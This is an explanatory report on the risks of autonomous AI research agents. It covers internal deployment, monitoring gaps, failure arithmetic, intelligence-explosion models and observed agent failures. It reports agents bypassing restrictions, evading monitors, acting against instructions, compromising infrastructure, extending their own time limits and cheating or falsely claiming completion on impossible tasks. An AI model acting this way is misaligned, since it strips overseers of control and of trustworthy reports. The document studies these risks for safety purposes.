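Fixing a broken experiment and getting around a security barrier take similar skills. In both cases the agent has to work out what is blocking it, think of other routes and try them. MIRI argues that the machinery that could make a superintelligence dangerous also makes it work, so developers can't find a separate dangerous part and remove it.

Bengio and colleagues explain why research skills tend to come with dangerous ones. Learning systems benefit from training across many subjects, because ideas from one help with another, and the resulting generalists may have abilities that nobody trained them for. AI research also requires programming, which is useful for hacking. A system that knows only about protein structures is unlikely to be able to escape containment. A general-purpose model used as a tool may have the same dangerous skills as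 an autonomous researcher, but a person decides each next step.

An autonomous researcher could plausibly find ways around small restrictions. Reward hacking already involves finding routes that designers did not foresee, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as commonplace. Whether an agent can escape a well-built sandbox is a separate empirical question that depends on both the sandbox and the agent.

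Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much stronger claim that an AI able to solve alignment would be smart enough to be "dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that solving alignment takes a deep understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. They also argue that people would struggle to tell a correct solution from a trap. If developers reject every plan in which they spot a flaw, they may end up with a plan whose flaws they can't see. In the book, they add that an AI of human ability would fail at the problem just as people have.

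The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that an AI can be capable enough to help without being too dangerous to use. It suggests that developers may only need agents they can trust with machine learning projects that take a person about a year. Thousands of these agents together might accomplish more than any genius, but the essay argues that running many copies of a trustworthy agent would not give them a motive to take over. A commenter replies that an agent able to handle a year of setbacks would probably be a general reasoner, and could therefore question why it was doing the project.

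This exchange shows that ability and inclination are separate questions, but not that developers can build the trustworthy agent. The essay's author concedes that early agents of this kind might scheme by default and objects mainly to Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

Getting around a restriction is also very different from seizing power. A brilliant human researcher can't take over a country through research skill alone, because that would also require money, allies, control of machines and a way to overcome resistance. A Lawfare article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions they do not settle. Bengio and colleagues reply that an AI could run many copies of itself, hack computers and pay or persuade people to act for it, and that the head of an organisation can already do the whole job remotely. Their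 scenarios assume superhuman skill at several of these things, well beyond competence at research.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the link between intelligence and power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects spread over decades as institutions adapted. On their view, an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor roles before people trusted it with important ones, and a badly misaligned system would fail before it got that far. This is a good reply to scenarios where society suddenly hands control to an untested machine. It is less reassuring about an agent that obtains access without permission, or about internal deployment, where a company can give its newest agents important work before outsiders have seen how they behave.

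### Danger without hidden goals

Mitchell and colleagues argue against fully autonomous agents because ordinary errors, security holes and misplaced trust are enough to make autonomy risky. Their argument does not rely on any theory of agents' goals.

One scale of AI agents' autonomy has five levels, based on how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between two branches of the program, and at the third, it chooses which tools to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create a security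 breach that developers did not foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues then consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, security and safety. Mistakes can build on one another, so a research agent that mislabels its data at the start may run every later experiment on the wrong labels. An attacker can hijack an agent and make it send out confidential information. People who have seen a system work well most of the time may trust it when it is wrong. Some benefits also grow with autonomy, such as efficiency and the range of help an agent can give, but the researchers find no clear benefit in giving up human control completely.

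"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that risk grows with an agent's autonomy, drawing on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and earlier research. Its reasons are sound, but it doesn't measure rates of harm at each level of autonomy, so it cannot show how fast risk grows or whether the top level is unacceptable for every kind of work. Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The incident strongly supports requiring human approval before an irreversible action, but it is a weaker argument against letting an agent run a machine learning experiment, where most steps are reversible.

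The ability to write code is also an imperfect dividing line. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent with access to a bank account could empty it without writing any code of its own. A research agent that writes code in a sandbox with no network connection and no valuable data might do less damage. The access developers grant a research agent may therefore matter as much as its level of autonomy.

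## How can capability grow unmonitored, and what does scale add?

Developers tend to give the most access to agents that work inside the company, and these agents may run a model that nobody outside has tested. This can start a process in which agents' abilities and influence grow faster than anyone tracks them:

1. A company puts a new model to work on its own research before outside testers have finished with it.
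2. The model gains abilities from tools, stored notes, shared code and other agents, which tests of the model alone do not measure.
3. The agents' work grows faster than the number of people available to read it.
4. Some of that work goes into building the next model, and the process repeats.

Even if the agent has no bad goals and the company has nothing to hide, the process can leave three separate gaps: capability nobody has measured, activity nobody reads and effects nobody traces.

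### At work before release

Internal deployment includes unreleased models as well as internal versions of public models that have extra access or weaker safety filters, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues think these periods have become shorter, but agents now do much more work each week. At OpenAI, agents' total running time overtook researchers' working time only in about June 2026.

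Internal agents may have access to model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), training infrastructure and the systems that test models for safety. A member of the public using a chatbot can't access any of these. Internal use is also hard for outsiders to assess because they often need direct access to the developer's systems, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

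AI companies differ in how much safety testing they finish before deploying a model broadly inside the company. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, one developer said outside safety tests were finished before broad internal deployment, and another said they were finished afterwards. A third had completed only the outside tests for scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) beforehand. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use rather than after.

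In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves. They reason that a company whose agents speed up AI research gains less if its competitors can buy the same agents. Companies have not done this consistently. OpenAI was still restricting internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, but it released the model in early September.

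### Capability nobody has measured

An accurate test of a model can still understate what an agent built on that model can do. Stix and colleagues write about AI systems rather than models because prompts and the databases a system draws on strongly influence its capabilities. A research agent's stored notes are one such database. An agent that starts with notes from a thousand earlier agents on which methods failed might solve a problem that the same model can't solve in a test.

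Shared code has a similar effect. Once one agent has written a program that does a difficult job, every agent with access to the program can run it, including agents that could not have written it. Agents can also divide a project among themselves and check one another's work.

These additions can accumulate without any new model, so nothing prompts the company to repeat its tests. How much they add is uncertain, because old notes can mislead and the agents in ResearchGym had trouble coordinating even their own parallel experiments. Testing the whole system would help, but it is harder than testing a model, and Kinniment and colleagues found that even single models are becoming harder to measure. METR's estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on a scoring rule, so estimates for a large group of agents with shared notes will probably be even less reliable.

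### Activity nobody reads

A growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once, counting subagents that other agents start. These researchers can read the final results but probably not every command that led to them. Delaney and colleagues warn that the pace of automated research could strain people's ability to oversee it.

Companies can start agents faster than they can hire people to read the agents' work, so they use other AI systems as monitors. These monitors can read far more than people can, but they have weaknesses too. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a review for METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

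Long projects are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes sequences of actions that each looked acceptable but together led to outcomes nobody would have approved. A monitor that checks commands one at a time can miss such a sequence even if it reads every command. To catch it, the monitor has to follow the agent's work over hours or days and judge what it is leading to.

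### Effects nobody traces

Someone could read everything an agent did and still not know its later effects. The agent's code may be used in a training program, or its data in a test, and influence a model that the company releases months later. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) considers an AI system that can call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs. It argues that no single checkpoint, such as a review of outputs or a periodic audit, would capture the combined risk.

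Sabotage of AI research is one of three main harms that Delaney and colleagues describe. A misaligned model could corrupt the training data, the tests or the AI graders that its developer uses to make the next model, and the damage could compound over several generations. Stix and colleagues describe a company that unknowingly uses a scheming system to automate its AI research, or even its safety research. These scenarios are hypothetical, but an honest mistake could spread the same way. If an agent writes a faulty safety test and nobody notices, every later model that takes the test gets an unreliable result.

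An agent's effects can also spread beyond the company running it. An OpenAI agent found a better way to train a small language model and posted it to a public contest, despite instructions to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI could trace the method through these entries because the contestants credited their source, but people and agents often reuse code without doing so.

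Outsiders may not even hear of the original event. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page and that the company did not disclose it. When a company doesn't disclose an event, the people affected are as unable to look for further effects as they would be if no one could trace it.

### How rare failures add up

An invented example shows how the number of agents matters. Suppose that a company's agents carry out *N* tasks a day. On each task there is a probability *p* that the agent takes a serious out-of-scope action, meaning one well beyond what its user authorised. A monitor catches a share *m* of these actions. The expected number of misses a day is:

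*N* × *p* × (1 − *m*)

If agents run 200,000 tasks a day and each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an action, they take two a day on average. A monitor that catches 95% of them misses an average of one every ten days. The table varies these illustrative assumptions.

| Case | Tasks a day | Probability per task | Share caught | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 10 days |
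| Model 100 times safer | 200,000 | 1 in 10 million | 95% | 1,000 days |
| Ten times as many tasks | 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 1 day |
| Model twice as safe but harder to monitor | 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 80% | 5 days |

Running a given model on more tasks increases the risk, but a safer model can more than compensate. A company that runs ten times as many tasks and cuts the probability of a miss on each task a hundredfold ends up with a tenth as many misses. In the last row, misses double even though the model misbehaves half as often, which shows why both misbehavior and monitoring need to be measured. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), AI models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, and GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring.

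If misses are independent and happen once every 1,000 days on average, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 31%. A missed action is not necessarily a disaster, since the harm it does depends on what the agent could access.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to chatbots. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, gives one harmful answer a day on average.

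Nobody knows *p* precisely. If testers see no serious action in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 300,000 clean trials to support a bound of 1 in 100,000, and about 30 million to support 1 in 10 million. The monitor's catch rate is also hard to establish, because a company can count the actions its monitor catches but not the ones it misses.

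### Why failures may come together

The formula gives the correct average even if failures are related, as long as *p* and *m* are correct. Related failures change how the misses are spread over time. An average of 0.1 misses a day could mean one miss every ten days, or 1,000 misses on a single day once every 27 years. In the second case, a company could go decades without a miss and learn almost nothing about the risk from that record.

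Shared weights make such clusters more likely, because copies of a model tend to react to the same situation in similar ways. If a software update blocks a folder that agents need, and the model usually responds to a block by looking for a way around it, thousands of copies could try to bypass the block on the same morning.

Monitors can share weaknesses. If two monitors each miss 5% of serious actions and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.25%. If they run on the same model and miss the same actions, together they still miss 5%.

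When agents communicate, one agent's failure can spread to others, even if they run on different models. For example, one agent might find a way around a restriction and record it in the shared notes as a useful tip, and agents that would never have looked for it might then use it. Agents could also collude, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines as secret cooperation among some of the agents in a system, for their own gain and at the expense of the other agents or the rules. The paper also lists "cognitive monoculture", a lack of variety in how AI scientists think, among the current limitations of such systems.

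Copies of a model do not behave identically, because language models choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave small open models 313 harmful requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. A few copies would therefore comply with a request that most refused, so copies vary partly independently of one another.

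The same study also found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a company's agents all start from the same instructions, an innocent edit to those instructions could raise *p* for every agent at once. The study tested only small chat models answering single requests, so it does not show how large the effect would be for research agents.

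### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers would like to know how often a model will misbehave before they run it on millions of tasks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict this from small tests. They estimate the probability *q* that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the model behaves well when they try it. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and larger sets of queries contain worse ones. The researchers convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *q*), and write ψ(*n*) for the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, the relationship is roughly a straight line:

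log(1/*n*) = *a* × ψ(*n*) + *b*

The forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment. One comparison used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous information from a model. In 86% of these forecasts, the predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one. The method has been tested on up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the original test used.

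Jones and colleagues also forecast whether models would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy their own weights elsewhere. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from working in a company's computer systems. The method also assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, which is a serious limitation for research agents because their job is to work on unfamiliar problems.

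Angell and colleagues made such estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing needed, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered copy was 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, they counted that answer as one hundredth of an answer.

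In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took users' conversations with an older model, replaced its last reply with one from the new model, and used AI graders to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. The researchers could compare the simulation with a test built from difficult prompts only for prohibited content, such as sexual material, where the simulation was right 92% of the time and the test 54%. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

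For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better on average than simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model, partly because many rates had hardly changed. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

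Those results come from chat, but OpenAI has begun to simulate agents too. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI used records of 120,000 internal agent sessions to simulate how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent. A language model imitated the agents' tools, so the simulated agents could not damage real systems. In OpenAI's later simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A company needs this kind of evidence about *p* before internal deployment, although a monitor can only flag what it recognises.

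OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the starting case in the table is within its range but the safer model is not. Detecting some kinds of misbehaviour also depends on the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to read in later models.

### Learning from scale

Large numbers of agents also make rare problems easier to find. In the starting case, a company running 200,000 tasks a day has about two serious actions a day, and its monitor catches nearly all of them. A company running 200 tasks a day would wait 500 days on average for the first one. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only once people use a model in the full range of real situations, and describes how reasoning models can find these failures from the way users respond.

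Shared weights also make bad habits easier to correct. A developer can correct a model once and replace every copy, whereas an employer who discovers a bad habit among 10,000 employees has to persuade each of them to change.

OpenAI's experience with a model built for long tasks supports this view. Limited internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only some that OpenAI judged minor. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

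Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, welcomed the pause but objected that repeated fixes can remove the latest visible symptom while the underlying problem grows. A few weeks without a serious incident can't show whether a fix solved the problem or only removed the symptom. Learning from failures also works only if somebody notices them and the first one is not catastrophic, so it protects much better against frequent small errors than against a rare, coordinated failure.

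Outsiders struggle to check whether the fixes work because the most informative data on models' behaviour is often available only to the companies that built them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Public data can partly fill this gap. When OpenAI repeated its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

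Pausing one model may not slow a company's research. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training and experiments it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A safeguard that covers only the newest model therefore leaves most of the computing power available for work it doesn't cover.

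## Could research agents speed up AI progress beyond human control?

Research agents could make AI progress too fast for people to test, correct and regulate, but the evidence so far does not settle whether they will. Agents already help build the models that later agents run on. If each generation helps more than the last, progress could keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less.

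AI systems could keep improving their successors at a steady or slowing pace, so recursive self-improvement would not necessarily cause an explosion. Most analyses examine what would happen if only the software improved, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

### When the loop accelerates

Better software lets the same chips do more research, but new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

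A simple model shows which effect wins. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *C* be all the research done so far. Suppose that:

*A* = *C*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the return to research. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research quadruples the software level. Suppose also that agents do all the research, at a rate proportional to *A*.

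To double *A*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the agents now work twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

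| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 1.6 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 59 months |

An explosion could be hard to recognise at first. After two years, software would be 16 times as good if *r* = 1 and about 32 times as good if *r* = 1.2, and a company with imprecise measurements might not be able to tell which path it was on. The model also has to fail eventually, because at *r* = 1.2 the doubling times shorten so quickly that *A* becomes infinite after about 55 months, which is impossible.

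Progress could start fast even if *r* is low. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, five doublings at *r* = 0.7 would take only about ten months. Progress could speed up this suddenly when agents first take over the research. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

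### Estimates of the return to research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It compares improvements in software efficiency with the number of published papers, a rough measure of research effort. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty extends below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed within the central range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

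Paper counts miss ideas that cross between fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design that owes much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. With about two thirds of the weight on computing power and the rest on staff, research input grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which gives an *r* just under 1. Two reasonable measures of research effort thus put *r* on opposite sides of the threshold. The second measure leaves out university research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of *r*.

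*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to using a single *r* at all. In models of this kind, enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both, because the tasks left to people would limit the overall pace if only efficiency improved, and the same computing power would be spread over more and more tasks if only capability improved. In the long run, progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1.

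| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depended most on the rate of efficiency progress, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

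The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which have become hard to measure for the newest models. This matters less because efficiency was the lower return in 80% of the simulations. A more serious limitation is that the model counts only the computing power that runs the agents, not what their experiments need, so the 49% figure is not a forecast.

### The computing-power bottleneck

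AI research is largely experimental, so agents have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a company adds agents but not chips, the agents may end up waiting for experiments to run.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Suppose computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, so that a 1% increase in computing power raises research input by about 0.67%. Doubling the number of agents without adding chips would then raise research input by only about 26%. The return that matters for an explosion would fall to a third of *r*, which would bring all their estimates below 1.

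A stricter version of the objection sets a ceiling on the pace of progress. Economists often describe production with the formula:

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is the thinking that people and agents do. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, *Y* cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), even with unlimited agents.

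| ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |

Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate from American manufacturing equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, progress could reach at most about six times today's pace, and it would slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that the ratio of labour to capital in the data behind such estimates often varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply the labour many thousands of times. It adds that the estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its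 best. These guesses are weak evidence, but factory data don't measure the effect of better researchers at all.

A better reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Sceptics answer that the important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Forethought points out that the world has been able to run fewer experiments of that size over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed.

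That argument depends on evidence that progress did not slow, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate quite weak. Chan and colleagues also find the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established that they must. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make.

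Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that a shortage of chips had little effect until late in an explosion. It puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%. This isn't comparable with Tadepalli's 49%, because Forethought defines an explosion much more strictly, as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. Effective training compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the software using it.

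### Waiting, coordination and judgement

Some research has to happen in sequence, even with plenty of chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

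Standard models of automated research leave out this limit and assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once, which rises as companies develop better ways to divide and combine agents' work. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the supply of research but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model.

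Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But copies also share biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Training runs can also cause delays because they can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Data could also run short, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts when a program can check the results, as it can for many changes to AI software. But progress in fields such as biology may have to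 wait for slower real-world experiments.

The remaining bottleneck is work that agents can't yet do well, especially choosing what to study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this kind of judgement. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and had several models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best model from April 2026, the figure was 64%. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Models improved on this test but were still much worse than researchers at their best.

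Anthropic argues that weak judgement would not prevent acceleration, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Tadepalli's model supports part of this argument. In it, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly enough. How quickly it will shrink is uncertain, and Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Human review is already a limit at Anthropic, where staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

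### Why speed is a safety problem

Safety work takes calendar time. Testers have to observe a model, engineers have to find the cause of a failure and repair it, and legislators have to agree on rules. If AI progress became ten times as fast, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. By the end of a five-week safety test, the tested model would be as outdated as a year-old model is today.

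The faster AI progresses, the more ground a careful company loses when it pauses to make repairs. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. If progress had been ten times faster, a competitor that kept working would have made as much progress in those two weeks as it otherwise would in about 20. This is one reason some developers want joint limits on how fast capabilities advance.

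Some defences could speed up as well. Chan and colleagues expect cyberattacks and cyberdefences to keep pace, because AI can accelerate both. Biology is less favourable to defenders. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

Speed also makes it harder to correct a misaligned system. If agents take over most of the research, people may lose the expertise they need to notice faults, including the kind of sabotage described earlier. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Anthropic presents this as one possibility. Another is that well-aligned models will solve alignment problems that people couldn't, or stop development if they fail.

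Fortune reports that many safety experts fear alignment will not keep up with other capabilities. OpenAI shares some of this concern and says it does not yet know how "to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It adds that the possible benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

### Explosion or gradual acceleration?

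Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because judgement does not improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends only on computing power and how quickly they find more efficient methods.

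Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards the middle case. It considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. That is a reason to expect further progress in the near term, but a curve that will later flatten can look the same early on.

Others expect only gradual gains. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that within a few years AI will become reliable at many tasks it once managed only 1–5% of the time. It does not predict systems so intelligent that they transform whole fields. On this view, AI will be much better than people at writing code and finding bugs, but largely the same constraints will still limit software development.

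Anthropic's results fit part of this account. In one of its standard tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these results don't mean real training would speed up by the same amount, because the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was. A model can therefore be far better than people at a well-defined part of research while the whole process speeds up much less.

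Gradual progress could still be too fast for safety work. If *r* were exactly 1 and AI software became twice as good every six months, there would be no explosion, but the software would be about a thousand times as good after five years.

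## What have agents done when they went wrong?

Observed failures range from an agent trying to extend its own time limit to hundreds of agents breaking into another company's computers. The serious cases mostly come from tests of hacking skill, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often research agents misbehave.

Some of the mildest cases involve The AI Scientist, whose first version Sakana AI presented in 2024. The company reported that when experiments ran past the time limit its researchers had set, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person intervened.

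These episodes show that an agent may treat a limit as one more obstacle if it can change that limit. They don't show that the system was trying to escape control, since it could edit the code that contained the limit, there was little sandboxing, and the relaunching looks like an ordinary programming error. Most of the failures that Yamada and colleagues list for the later version are more mundane, such as faulty experiments and duplicated figures.

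### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers measure how often a model cheats by giving it impossible tasks, where any apparent success must be a cheat or a false report. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results from the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

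*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), reports how often two other models cheated, with and without an instruction not to.

| Impossible tasks | Model | No such instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
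| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every comparison. Telling the models not to cheat usually helped, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the interface tasks when given that instruction, so developers can't rely on an instruction alone.

Later models have improved on related tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had a rate of 4.2% on a test of misleading claims about its own capabilities, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rates were 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

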